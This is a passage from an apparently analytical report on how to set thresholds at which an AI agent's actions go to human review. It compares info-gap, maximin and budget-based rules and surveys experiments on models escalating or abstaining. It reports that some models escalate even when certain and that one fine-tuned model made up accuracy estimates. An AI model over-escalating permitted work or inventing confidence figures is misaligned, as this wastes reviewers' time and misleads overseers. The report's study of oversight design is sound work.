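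A limit of 60 cents costs the company money by both colleagues' standards. If a harm costs $100, the most robust threshold would cost $533 per 1,000 actions, which is $127 more than necessary. If a harm costs $10,000, it would cost about $1,020, or $282 more than necessary. Info-gap analysis counts neither loss, because the $533 is within the limit and the $1,020 arises at a ratio beyond the range over which any threshold could keep the cost within the limit.

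The implications of the same limit also vary widely between agents. The table uses a limit of 0.5 review costs per action and the distributions from earlier sections.

| Distribution of risk | Highest ratio at which any threshold meets the limit | Review rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 0% |
| Running example | 370 | 43% |
| Lognormal | 3,800 | 34% |
| Power-law tail, exponent ½ | 86,000 | 29% |
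| Two clusters | 470,000 | 5% |
| Every action at 0.1% | 500 | 0% |

For the agent with uniform risks, the company can meet a limit of half a review cost per action only by reviewing nothing, and only if a harm costs no more than a review. For the agent with two clusters, it can meet the same limit even if a harm costs as much as 470,000 reviews. As with minimax regret, a company with several agents should apply the rule once, to their total cost, because the proof then gives the same ratio for every gate.

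Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2019), in *Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty*, make a more confident case for the method. They study how a government should divide its defence budget when it knows very little about the likelihood or outcome of war, and conclude that robust satisficing will usually be preferable to maximising expected utility. Their argument applies best to a company with a clear idea of what is good enough, such as the 60 cents at which its agent breaks even. A company that only wants its costs to be low has no such figure, and any limit it picks will be hard to defend.

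### Wald's rule and the missing top of the range

Abraham Wald's older rule, "maximin", is to choose the option with the best worst case. This means maximising the minimum reward or, equivalently, minimising the maximum cost. For a review gate, it means acting on the highest ratio in the range.

If the range of ratios has no upper bound, any threshold that lets a risky action through has an unlimited worst-case cost. Reviewing everything is then the only acceptable policy, at a cost of one review per action. Info-gap analysis avoids this extreme because the cost limit determines how high a ratio to prepare for. But if the company is willing to pay for one review per action, info-gap analysis also leads to reviewing everything, because that policy meets the limit at any ratio.

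The proof above shows that an info-gap analysis with limit B gives the same threshold as Wald's rule with K as the top of the range. For example, a limit of 0.74 gives the same threshold as a range with a top of 10,000. The choice between the methods therefore depends on whether the company knows more about the cost it can bear or about the worst harm it could suffer.

*The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024) describes a rule that resembles minimax regret but divides the cost by the lowest possible cost instead of subtracting it. In the running example, the company minimizes the largest ratio by acting on a k of about 1,620, so it never pays more than about 33% above the lowest possible cost. This k is lower than the 2,150 that minimax regret gives, because the same loss in dollars is a larger share of the total when harms cost less.

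### Sniedovich's criticism

Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher at the University of Melbourne, has campaigned against info-gap theory since 2006. He restates his case in *Review 2-2022* (2022).

 He has two main objections: that the theory repackages older ideas, and that it examines too few of the possibilities.

The older ideas are Wald's maximin rule and the radius of stability, a measure from the 1960s of how far a system can be disturbed from a chosen setting before it breaks down. Sniedovich shows that info-gap robustness has the same mathematical form as this radius, which is a special case of maximin. The radius works well for small disturbances. But he argues that under severe uncertainty the best guess may be little more than a wild guess, with nothing to suggest that the truth lies near it. A decision can be very robust close to the guess and fragile everywhere else. *Fooled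 by local robustness* (Sniedovich, 2012) calls such local measures "utterly unsuitable" when the range of possibilities is vast and nobody can judge their likelihood. His *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) gives a theorem that large parts of that range may have no effect on the result.

Ben-Haim denies that his method is a worst-case analysis. In a 2019 chapter, he writes that it doesn't require knowing the worst case or having reliable probabilities, and that it looks for an adequate outcome instead of the best one. When uncertainty has no bound, every option's worst case may be unboundedly bad, in which case comparing worst cases doesn't help to choose between the options.

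Ecologists have also defended the theory. Regan and colleagues (2005) used it to reanalyse an earlier decision problem, arguing that a decision can turn out badly because it was based on wrong probabilities and values. In *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), Sniedovich quotes a 2006 paper, co-written by the ecologist Mark Burgman, that recommends info-gap analysis as "standard practice" in computer-aided planning of nature reserves. Burgman and Regan later replied to Sniedovich that the theory fills a gap in ecological applications. In *Response to Burgman and Regan* (2014), Sniedovich answered that Wald's rule and the radius of stability had filled any such gap decades earlier.

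For a review gate, Sniedovich is right that the method is a form of maximin, as the proof above shows. Ben-Haim is also right that the company need not name a worst case, although its limit implies one. The objection about local robustness matters little when only the cost of harm is uncertain. The ratios at which a threshold meets the limit then form one unbroken range starting at zero, so the company can measure the whole range or only the part above its guess and get the same result. The objection is much stronger when both costs are equally uncertain, because the guess alone sets the threshold, so the threshold is only as reliable as the guess. The theorem about ignored regions applies in either case. For example, with a limit of 0.6 and an uncertain cost of harm, the company would choose the same threshold whether the worst plausible harm cost $2,000 or $2 million.

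### Searching the whole range

Sniedovich's remedy is to examine the entire set of possibilities, or a sample that represents it. Robust decision-making, a method developed mainly at the American research organisation RAND, does roughly this. Analysts run a computer model of a plan thousands of times under different assumptions, then use statistical algorithms to find simple descriptions of the conditions in which the plan fails. They revise the plan to cope with those conditions and repeat the process. RAND's researchers and others have applied the method to water management, energy policy and terrorism insurance.

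A company could use this method to vary the cost ratio together with the catch rate and the errors in its risk scores. It might find that a threshold breaks the cost limit mainly when harms are expensive and the scorer underrates the risk of payments, and respond by capping payments instead of moving the threshold. The search can therefore lead to options that were not on the original list. It usually describes trade-offs rather than identifying a single best choice, so the colleagues would still have to decide which failures to accept. If the ratio is the only uncertain quantity, thousands of simulations would add little to the table of tolerable ratios above.

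### Inspections at the border

Port inspection is much like the review gate, since inspectors can't open every container and don't know how likely each one is to hold something dangerous. In *Inspections to Avert Terrorism* (2005), Moffitt, Stranlund and Field applied info-gap ideas to the search for a terrorist weapon in shipping containers. More inspection always lowers the risk of a successful attack, but they found that it can reduce robustness when the requirement also covers inspection costs. The same happens in the running example when the review rate is too high for the limit.

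*Robust Inspection for Invasive Species with a Limited Budget* (Moffitt, Stranlund and colleagues, 2006) considers a hypothetical port that receives 1,000 ships a year, one of which may carry an invasive species. The probability p that the species is aboard one of the ships is unknown, and letting it in would cost $100 million. The cost of inspections grows roughly with the square of their number, and a budget of $5 million pays for 224. The chosen plan must be one that every risk-averse person would prefer to a benchmark in which inspectors search 950 ships and the species still has a 5% chance of getting in.

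Moffitt and colleagues find that 68 inspections are more robust than 224. With 68, the plan meets the requirement for any p up to 0.521. Their formulas give a limit of 0.434 with 224 inspections and 0.508 with none. They describe 68 inspections as spending about half the budget, but their cost formula gives about $0.46 million, which is less than a tenth of the budget.

The benchmark, searching 950 ships, costs about $90 million. This is nearly as much as the invasion it is meant to prevent, so a plan can beat it simply by being cheap, and inspecting nothing does almost as well as the recommended plan. If the port wanted the lowest expected cost, 224 inspections would be better than 68 whenever p exceeded about 0.29, and would save more than $3 million at a p of 0.5. The "more robust" plan of 68 inspections thus has the higher expected cost at the high probabilities that robustness is supposed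 to guard against. Moffitt and colleagues also show that their method has no advantage over simpler rules when a failure costs vastly more than near-complete inspection, which is a serious restriction for agents that could do very expensive harm.

Sniedovich does not count this line of work as info-gap analysis. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), he points out that Moffitt and co-authors measure the size of the whole set of acceptable possibilities, without centring it on a best guess.

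Troffaes and Gosling's study of imported animals uses a limit on expected cost, as the review gate does. Inspectors test some of a herd of 250 animals for a dangerous disease without knowing the probability that any one animal is infected. Missing an infection costs 10 million units, destroying a herd after a positive test costs 100,000, and the cost of testing rises steeply with the number of animals tested. In the journal version, they report the most robust number of tests for a series of cost limits.

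| Limit on expected cost | Animals tested | Highest tolerable infection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 2 | 0.021% |
| 1 million | 4 | 0.043% |
| 2 million | 6 | 0.091% |
| 3 million | 10 | 0.148% |
| 4 million | 13 | 0.216% |

For the herd, an eightfold increase in the limit raises the tolerable probability about tenfold. In the running example, raising the limit from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the tolerable ratio sixteenfold, so relaxing the limit slightly has a much larger effect there.

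Troffaes and Gosling also ran a Bayesian analysis. With an average infection probability of 0.16%, testing 10 animals gave the lowest expected cost, 3 million. Info-gap analysis gives the same number of animals for a cost limit of 3 million. They do not find the match surprising, since both calculations assume a similar degree of uncertainty.

The study varies the risk but holds the cost of a missed infection fixed, although that cost is also uncertain. Government experts had estimated that an outbreak of an unknown disease could cost Britain between £0.5 billion and £6 billion. Moffitt and colleagues likewise fix the cost of an invasion at $100 million. Neither study therefore tests the method when the cost of harm is uncertain, which is what the two colleagues disagree about.

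## The view that the review budget or the miss rate should be fixed instead

Averaging, minimax regret and info-gap analysis all require the two colleagues to express harms and reviews in the same unit. A company can avoid this and leave out the cost ratio by fixing something it can count, either the share of actions that people review or the number of misses it will accept.

A company knows how many reviewers it employs and how long a review takes, so it can set a review budget from those facts, while the cost of a leaked address is partly a matter of opinion. A fixed review rate also doesn't jump when somebody revises a disputed cost estimate. In *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, Pietraszek (2005) simulated classifiers that may decline to answer and found that the assumed cost of declining had a large effect on how many cases they declined. A cost-based rule can also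 require more reviews than the staff can do. When Turan tested a gate on 125 deliberately difficult actions, the assumed costs led it to send almost all of them to a person.

### Two rules without a cost ratio

Pietraszek proposed two alternatives. The bounded-abstention rule caps the share of cases that a classifier may decline and minimises the cost of errors on the rest. For a review gate, this means reviewing the riskiest actions that fit within a budget. The bounded-improvement rule caps the cost of errors and has the classifier decline as few cases as possible, so a gate would review only as many actions as needed to keep expected misses below a target.

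Pietraszek sets the budget by dividing the speed at which people process cases by the speed at which cases arrive. A reviewer who spends one minute on each action can check 480 actions in an eight-hour day. If the agent takes 9,600 actions a day, the budget is 5% of them.

A miss target needs a defined denominator, either unreviewed actions or all actions. Pietraszek averages errors over the cases the classifier decides itself, which for a gate means misses per unreviewed action. A company may care more about misses per action overall. If perfect reviewers check 90% of actions, one miss per 1,000 unreviewed actions is one miss per 10,000 actions overall. The examples below use the overall rate.

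### Why the best rule is still a threshold

Suppose a gate reviews an action with a 1% risk and runs another with a 2% risk unreviewed. Reviewing the second instead of the first reduces expected misses by 0.01 without adding a review. A swap like this improves any rule that reviews a safer action while skipping a riskier one, so the best rule for a fixed review budget reviews the riskiest actions first. The same rule is best for a fixed miss target, because it meets the target with the fewest reviews.

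Chow derived the threshold for a capped rejection rate in 1957, implicitly assuming that risk varies smoothly. Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, proved the result without that assumption. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* added a proof for the bounded-improvement rule and showed that both bounded rules have the same form as the cost-based one. All three rules compare the expected loss with a threshold, and may require a random choice among cases exactly at the threshold. If the riskiest 5% of actions all have a 10% risk and reviewers have time for only 1% of all actions, the gate should send them a random fifth of that 5%.

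A company can calculate the threshold directly from a cost ratio. With a fixed review budget, it has to estimate the threshold from past actions, because the gate must either pass each action or send it to a person before the rest of the day's actions arrive. For a 5% budget, the company uses the score that 5% of its logged actions exceeded. If the log holds 10,000 independent actions, this threshold will usually send between 4.6% and 5.4% of similar actions to a person.

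A review budget is also easier to apply than a miss target, because the risk scores only have to put actions in the right order and the company doesn't need to know which logged actions did harm. *STARS* (2026), for example, scores the risk each time an agent invokes a skill, so that the riskiest uses can go to the top of a short review list. A miss target requires calibrated scores or a long record of outcomes.

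### The ratio that a budget implies

A review budget determines a threshold, t, and so implies a cost ratio, which is 1/t if reviewers are perfect. The table shows the implied ratios for the lognormal agent, whose median risk is 0.0001.

| Review budget | Threshold | Implied cost ratio | Expected misses per 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 47 | 7.2 |
| 5% | 0.44% | 226 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 0.19% | 523 | 2.2 |

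Raising the budget from 5% to 10% adds 500 reviews per 10,000 actions and prevents about 1.4 more harms. That is one harm for about every 350 reviews, so the increase is worthwhile only if a harm costs more than those reviews. A manager who decides whether to hire the extra reviewers is therefore judging, perhaps unknowingly, whether it does. If reviewers catch only half of the harmful actions they see, all the implied cost ratios double.

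The same budget implies very different ratios for different agents.

| Distribution of risk | Ratio implied by a 1% budget | By a 5% budget | By a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1.1 | 2 | 4 |
| Lognormal | 47 | 226 | 523 |
| Power-law tail, exponent ½ | 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Two clusters | 10 | Anything from 10 to 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

A company that gave every agent a 5% review budget would treat the same harm as over a thousand times more costly when the power-law agent causes it than when the agent in the running example does. It can avoid this by pooling its reviewers and ranking all the agents' actions together.

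Fixing the review budget doesn't reduce the loss from misjudging the ratio between the cost of a harm and the cost of a review. Suppose reviews cost $1 each and the company reviews 5% of the lognormal agent's actions. Compared with the best threshold, this wastes about $9 per 1,000 actions if a harm costs $100, and about $3,000 if a harm costs $10,000. Choosing the threshold by minimax regret would limit the waste to about $220 in either case, but the company would have to review 29% of actions.

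### Which disagreements a budget removes

Two colleagues will rank an agent's actions in the same order even if one thinks every harm costs 100 times as much as the other does. With a fixed budget of reviews, they would therefore choose the same actions to review, although they may still disagree about how large the budget should be.

Disagreement about the relative cost of different harms can change which actions get reviewed. When harms differ, the gate should rank actions by expected harm, pH, instead of by risk alone. Suppose reviewers have time for two of the four actions below. Both colleagues think losing a database would cost $10,000, but the first thinks a leaked file would cost $1,000 and the second thinks it would cost $50,000.

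| Action | Risk | Possible harm | Expected harm, first colleague | Expected harm, second colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the structure of a live database | 0.5% | Deleted database | $50 | $50 |
| Clear out old database records | 0.2% | Deleted database | $20 | $20 |
| Email a spreadsheet to a client | 1% | Leaked file | $10 | $500 |
| Share a link to a folder | 0.3% | Leaked file | $3 | $150 |

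Although the two colleagues have the same budget and risk scores, the first would review the two database actions and the second would review the two file actions. Multiplying all of the first colleague's cost estimates by 100 would not change that colleague's choices.

Ranking by risk alone would select the spreadsheet and the change to the live database. This would prevent $60 of expected harm by the first colleague's figures and $550 by the second's, compared with $70 and $650 for the colleagues' own choices. It is a decent compromise here only because each type of harm happens to have one action near the top of the list.

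Another option is to give each type of harm its own budget. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) takes a similar approach to classifiers, capping the share of cases a classifier can decline in each of two classes. In a dataset of 4,177 abalone, a classifier under Pietraszek's single cap of 30% declined 73% of the rarer class and 27% of the other. With a separate 30% cap for each class, the figures were 28% and 29%.

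Separate budgets still imply a view of how the two types of harm compare. If each type gets one review, those reviews again go to the spreadsheet and the change to the live database. That is the best use of two reviews only if a leak is between a fifth and five-thirds as harmful as a deleted database. The first colleague thinks a leak is a tenth as harmful and the second thinks it is five times as harmful, so neither estimate falls within that range.

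Considering more than risk when choosing what to review can make a fixed budget more effective, even if the weights given to each factor are rough. *Risk Is Not Review Value* compared two ways of choosing 20% of a language model's answers for review. On a measure of remaining exposure to errors, where lower is better, ranking by the estimated value of a review scored 0.716 and ranking by risk alone scored 0.881. Random changes of up to 0.3 in the hand-set weights reversed this advantage in only about 16% of trials, but it disappeared when all the weights moved by 0.2 in the same direction.

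### What one more review is worth

Economists call the value of one more unit of a limited resource its shadow price. Weinstein and Zeckhauser explain in *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation* (1973) how a shadow price arises when a public agency chooses projects within a fixed budget. In their example, the agency has 70 units to spend on five projects.

| Net benefit | Units used | Benefit per unit | Share funded |
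|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 4 | All |
| 100 | 40 | 2.5 | All |
| 60 | 30 | 2 | Two-thirds |
| 20 | 20 | 1 | None |
| 30 | 40 | 0.75 | None |

An extra unit of budget would go to the partly funded project and add a benefit of 2. The cut-off therefore equals the shadow price. Weinstein and Zeckhauser add that the benefit and the budget can be measured in different units, which makes the method attractive for harms without a market price.

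For the lognormal agent with a 5% budget, the next action in line has a risk of 0.44%. Reviewing it would be worth $44 if a harm costs $10,000 and 44 cents if a harm costs $100. Since a reviewer's minute costs $1, the colleague with the $10,000 estimate would hire more reviewers and the colleague with the $100 estimate would employ fewer. But on a day when the company can't change its staffing, the wage doesn't matter. Reviewing one action then means not reviewing another, and both colleagues would use the available time in the same way. The case for a budget is strongest over periods too short to change staffing.

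Even then, the company shouldn't plan to use every minute of its reviewers' time. Pietraszek's calculation assumes that cases arrive at a constant speed. If they arrive at random, a queue forms. In *Queue & AI*, the average wait before a review starts is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × the average length of a review,

where ρ is the share of time that reviewers are busy and v measures how much the length of reviews varies. If every review takes exactly one minute, v is 0. An action then waits half a minute on average when the reviewer is busy 50% of the time, 4.5 minutes at 90% and almost 50 minutes at 99%.

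The paper turns this delay into a price. Let θ be the cost of the extra waiting that one more unit of review time causes, K the cost of an error that escapes, and κ the rate at which reviewing removes risk. A reviewer who spends time r on a draft with risk p faces a total cost of

θr + Kpe^(−κr).

Review initially reduces expected losses at a rate of κKp, so it is worth starting only if κKp exceeds θ, which means p must exceed θ/(κK). This threshold is the earlier formula c/(eH) with the cost of congestion in place of the wage.

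In one numerical example, high-risk drafts become more common but the total number of drafts stays the same. Riskier drafts take longer to review and cause more rework, which raises the cost of congestion from 0.43 to 1.32 and the threshold from 10.6% to 32.9%, even though the share of time the team is busy rises only from 50% to 62%. The assumed cost of an error stays the same, but its ratio to the cost of review time falls by two-thirds.

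The price is harder to calculate when several agents share one person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that lack some information and can either search for it or ask. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no ranking computed separately for each agent is optimal, because the cost of a question depends on which other questions are waiting. Their policy estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% below that of three standard rules. Pooling reviewers and ranking actions by expected harm may therefore be too simple if some waiting tasks are much more urgent than others.

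### When the agent's risks change

One objection to a fixed review rate is that it leads to too little review when an agent's work becomes riskier and too much when it becomes safer. The next table shows what happens with the lognormal agent when every action becomes ten times as risky or a tenth as risky. Each cell gives the review rate and the expected misses per 10,000 actions.

| What the company fixes | Usual risks | Ten times as risky | A tenth as risky |
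|---|---|---|---|
| A cost ratio of 226 | 5%; 3.6 | 26%; 6.9 | 0.4%; 0.9 |
| A review budget of 5% | 5%; 3.6 | 5%; 36 | 5%; 0.4 |
| A target of 3.6 misses | 5%; 3.6 | 36%; 3.6 | 0%; 1.4 |

The objection is right about budgets. With a fixed budget, if risks rise tenfold, people review the same actions as before and misses also rise tenfold. The implied cost ratio falls from 226 to 23. If risks fall tenfold, the ratio rises to about 2,300, and reviewers spend most of their time on actions that would not need review at a ratio of 226.

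A miss target errs in the opposite direction. It requires more review than the fixed ratio does when risks rise, and none when they fall, even though some reviews would still be worth doing.

The example from *Queue & AI* shows that a fixed review budget has the same weakness. Under the model's formulas, when high-risk drafts become more common, the share of drafts that people review rises from about 75% to 90%, even though the threshold for review also rises. To keep that share at 75%, the team would have had to raise the threshold to about 59% instead of 32.9%.

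Defenders of budgets can reply that a company can revise them, and a budget does make some changes in risk easy to notice. With the lognormal agent's usual risks, perfect reviewers who check 480 actions a day would block about 10. If every action became ten times as risky, they would block about 81, so the company could notice the change within a day. Reviewers need such a signal. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes reviewers who received thousands of alerts a day and couldn't tell whether uninteresting alerts meant a calm day or a badly set threshold. They gave up on the alerts and went back to inspecting the data by hand.

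A company can also adjust the agent's speed instead of the threshold. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. If the load exceeds it, the company should slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. In the table, keeping the ratio at 226 when risks rise tenfold means reviewing 26% of actions, so the same reviewers could support about a fifth as many actions. Wang and colleagues mention that when staffing is tight, the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust the thresholds at which its customer-service agents escalate. This keeps the staff from being overloaded but doesn't address a rise in risk.

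Revisions can also reduce the amount of review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends using data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, instead of fixing its level of autonomy in advance.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) automates such adjustments with a controller that makes an agent more cautious after each failure and slightly less cautious after each safe action. The long-run rate of losses converges to a chosen target, whatever the distribution of risk, provided that the most cautious settings eliminate harm. A gate could adjust its threshold in the same way. But with a target of one harm per 10,000 actions, a single harm would tighten the threshold as much as about 10,000 safe actions relax it. The controller becomes more cautious only after a harm has happened, so it suits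 frequent small losses better than rare disasters.

A monitor that checks for changes in the agent's inputs can react sooner, but it may also react to harmless changes. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) tested a monitor that orders more audits when its inputs shift. After a benign shift, it kept auditing almost every case. A second version updated its baseline for normal inputs once there was enough evidence of low risk, and its audit rate eventually fell to between 0.15% and 0.7%, depending on the budget. In the cases tested, it raised alarms about harmful shifts as quickly as the first version.

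A company can use these methods to learn that its budget is out of date, but the size of the new budget still depends on the cost of a harm. If the lognormal agent becomes ten times as risky, the colleague with a ratio of 100 would raise the review rate from 5% to 16%, and the one with a ratio of 10,000 would raise it to 84%.

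## What experiments found when they varied the ratio

Most of the review rates cited so far come from calculations with invented agents. Three studies measured what happens when the cost ratio changes, one in river monitoring, one in robotics and one with language models that decide when to ask for help. None of them tried a ratio above 500, and none observed a deployed agent. Turan's gate did handle agents' actions, but it used a fixed ratio of 50 and sent nearly all of the 125 actions to a person. Turan notes that a less extreme ratio would not have sent so many.

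### Warm days on the Columbia River

Water above 18°C can harm salmon migrating up the Columbia River in the north-western United States. Yu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from weather and river-flow records which days would be too warm, then tested it on 1,208 days from 2015 onwards. They counted a missed warm day as 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and a false alarm as 3 times as bad. Their main test assumed an expert reviewer who is always right. With such a reviewer, a day classified as safe is worth reviewing if the chance of a mistake is above 1%, and a day classified as too warm is worth reviewing if it is above 33%.

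| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost per day, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the classifier | 0% | About 2.6 |
| Follow the classifier, but issue warnings at a lower probability | 0% | 0.596 |
| Learned risk model | 44% | 0.567 |
| Chow's rule | 31% | 0.416 |
| Review every day | 100% | 1 |

Chow's rule here uses the classifier's own confidence. The learned model estimates the chance of an error from several signals, such as disagreement between classifiers and how unusual the day's conditions are. It ranked likely errors slightly better than the classifier's confidence did, but it cost more, mainly because it sent more cases to review. Most of the reduction in cost came from issuing warnings at a lower probability, which cut the cost from 2.6 to 0.596 without a reviewer. The equivalent for an agent is to block more actions automatically, which works well only if wrongly blocking an action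 costs as little as a false alarm did here.

Yu and colleagues then varied the cost of a miss from 1 review to 500. The learned model's review rate rose from 1.7% to 44%, or by 42 percentage points. In the running example, the same change would raise the rate by 45 points, 12 of them as the cost of a miss rose from 100 reviews to 500. The learned model's rate had already reached 44% at 100 reviews and stayed there up to 500. When a miss cost 5 reviews, the learned model cost slightly more than following the classifier (0.275 against 0.268), and when a miss cost 10, it cost 19% less.

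The plateau probably means the learned model was sending nearly every "safe" day to the expert. About 45% of the test days were in fact cool enough, and the cost of a miss doesn't affect the days the classifier calls too warm. If so, someone who puts the cost of a miss at 100 reviews and someone who puts it at 10,000 would choose the same review rate.

But they would agree partly because the risk scores were poor. Chow's rule reviewed fewer days and still lost slightly less to errors, so some safe days could be identified as safe. The learned model was trained on only 1,195 days, and the classifier was wrong on about 98 of them. Yu and colleagues say resolving risks near 1% would require a longer record.

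### Robots that fall back when unsure

The classifiers that Gaus and colleagues tested recognise what a person is doing from data such as video, gaze and movement. A robot using them acts on a prediction only if its uncertainty score is below a threshold, and otherwise defers. As the penalty for an error rose from 0.5 to 20 times the penalty for deferring, the best threshold fell from 1.0, at which the robot acts on every prediction, to 0.236, at which it defers often.

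Gaus and colleagues don't report the share of predictions that the robot would defer at each ratio, but their other results give a rough idea. On EGO4D, a set of videos filmed from the wearer's point of view, the classifier is wrong 36.5% of the time. The most confident tenth of its predictions are still wrong 19.9% of the time. Acting is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is below 1/k, which is 20% at a ratio of 5 and 5% at a ratio of 20. Unless some predictions in that top tenth are much more reliable than the rest, the robot should defer almost everything once the ratio is much above 5. It would then behave the same way at ratios of 100 and 10,000, as the agent with uniform risks nearly does.

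The choice of threshold affected the results far more than the choice of uncertainty score. In a simple driving simulation, the robot's collision rate rose from 7% to 35% as looser thresholds let it act more often. On EGO4D, seven different scores agreed on about 98% or more of the decisions to act or defer, but Gaus and colleagues had set each score's threshold so that all seven deferred the same share of predictions. A company that replaces its scorer but keeps the old threshold can still get a very different review rate, as the statin example showed.

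The scores also did not rank errors reliably until the classifier's accuracy passed about 33% on one dataset, 58% on EGO4D and 70% on the third.

### Language models that set their own threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on predictions such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. Each case came with a hint that included its own accuracy, such as "91% of applications were approved" for applicants with a high credit score. The model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate the case to a person.

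All eight models escalated less when the hint was more accurate, but they differed widely in how accurate it had to be before they escalated less than half the time. The table includes the two GPT-5 models mentioned earlier and six others. Each threshold is the accuracy at which a straight line fitted to the model's choices predicts that it will escalate half the time. A threshold of a implies a cost ratio of 1/(1 − a).

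| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None |

For the last two models, the fitted line gives an escalation rate above 50% even when the prediction is certain to be right, which no cost ratio can justify. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but the reverse was true for GPT-5.

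DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as an escalation, which means they should escalate when their accuracy is below 75%. The next table shows how often each model made the right choice.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No ratio, little or no reasoning | 62% | 65% |
| Ratio stated | 64% | 76% |
| More reasoning | 62% | 73% |
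| Both | 79% | 87% |

The smaller Qwen model hardly used the ratio unless it could reason first. Training worked much better than prompting. After fine-tuning on worked examples that multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly in at least 98% of cases on every task, including one it hadn't been trained on. The test used ratios from 2 to 50.

This near-perfect result depended on the hint. Without it, the share of right choices fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% at a ratio of 4. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. This did little damage at extreme ratios, where any plausible accuracy leads to the same choice. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model to apply a cost ratio but not to estimate a risk. An agent at work rarely gets a hint that states its chance of being wrong.

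### Putting the ratio in the prompt

Other experiments give models no such hint and vary the stated penalty for a wrong answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models hard questions and let them decline to answer. A right answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. This report's ratio therefore ran from 1.1 to 101, which would add 33 percentage points to the review rate in the running example. The models hardly changed how often they declined.

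Wang, Zhou and colleagues then asked each model for its confidence and applied the cost-based threshold to that number themselves, instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models in the comparison. But all ten still scored below zero because their stated confidence was far too high, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

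In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) found that wording can matter more than the ratio. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models with instructions to answer only above a stated probability of being right. Adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required probability from 50% to 90%, equivalent to raising the ratio from 2 to 10, lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The models barely used the required probability even when the prompt also stated how likely their answer was to be right. An agent that escalates more after a warning about harmful mistakes might therefore be reacting only to the mention of escalation, rather than weighing the harm.

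Some larger models do abstain more when told to use a higher confidence threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports this for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, although a one-point rise in the model's confidence offset only about two-thirds of a one-point rise in the threshold. Moon also cites work in which four leading models abstained more at higher thresholds but still did worse than a model that always abstained.

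Better models alone may not solve the problem. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which called for a refusal, and set a separate cost for each wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, compared with 61% for the older GPT-5. But it declined only 62% of the questions it should have refused, compared with 80% for GPT-5, and its overall score, which takes costs into account, was slightly lower. Letting models reason before they answered also produced more right answers but fewer proper refusals. Other language models estimated the costs, so the ranking depends partly on those estimates.

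Training can help here, as it does with escalation. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models with a fixed penalty for wrong answers and found that different penalties produced different levels of caution. Models trained for one penalty did better than a single model trained to handle several. But a company using a model trained for one penalty would have to retrain it whenever the company's estimate of the ratio changed. With an external gate, the company would only have to change one number. An external gate is therefore better when the ratio is disputed, provided that its risk scores are accurate enough.

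### How many harmless cases a high ratio needs

With a ratio of 10,000 the gate has to tell risks just above 0.01% from risks just below it. Suppose a company wants to stop reviewing some class of actions, such as edits to draft documents, and has seen n of them without a single harm. With perfect reviewers, it should leave the class unreviewed only if the risk is below 1/k. By the rule that showing a risk below q takes about 3/q harmless cases (the "rule of three"), it needs

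n ≥ 3k.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes this calculation for safety tests of AI models. The last column below converts the results into cost ratios.

| Cases without a harm | Highest risk at 95% confidence | Highest ratio at which the class can go unreviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1% | 100 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 174 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 701 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 10,000 |

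AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100, so even a perfect result on it would be too weak for the colleague who puts the ratio at 10,000.

Checking 3k actions at a cost of c each costs 3kc, which equals 3H because kc = H. Showing that a class of actions is safe enough to skip therefore costs about as much as three of the harms in question, whatever the ratio. A company that already reviews the whole class doesn't pay extra for this evidence but may have to wait a long time for it. Collecting 30,000 cases takes a month if the agent takes 1,000 such actions a day, and about eight years if it takes 10 a day.

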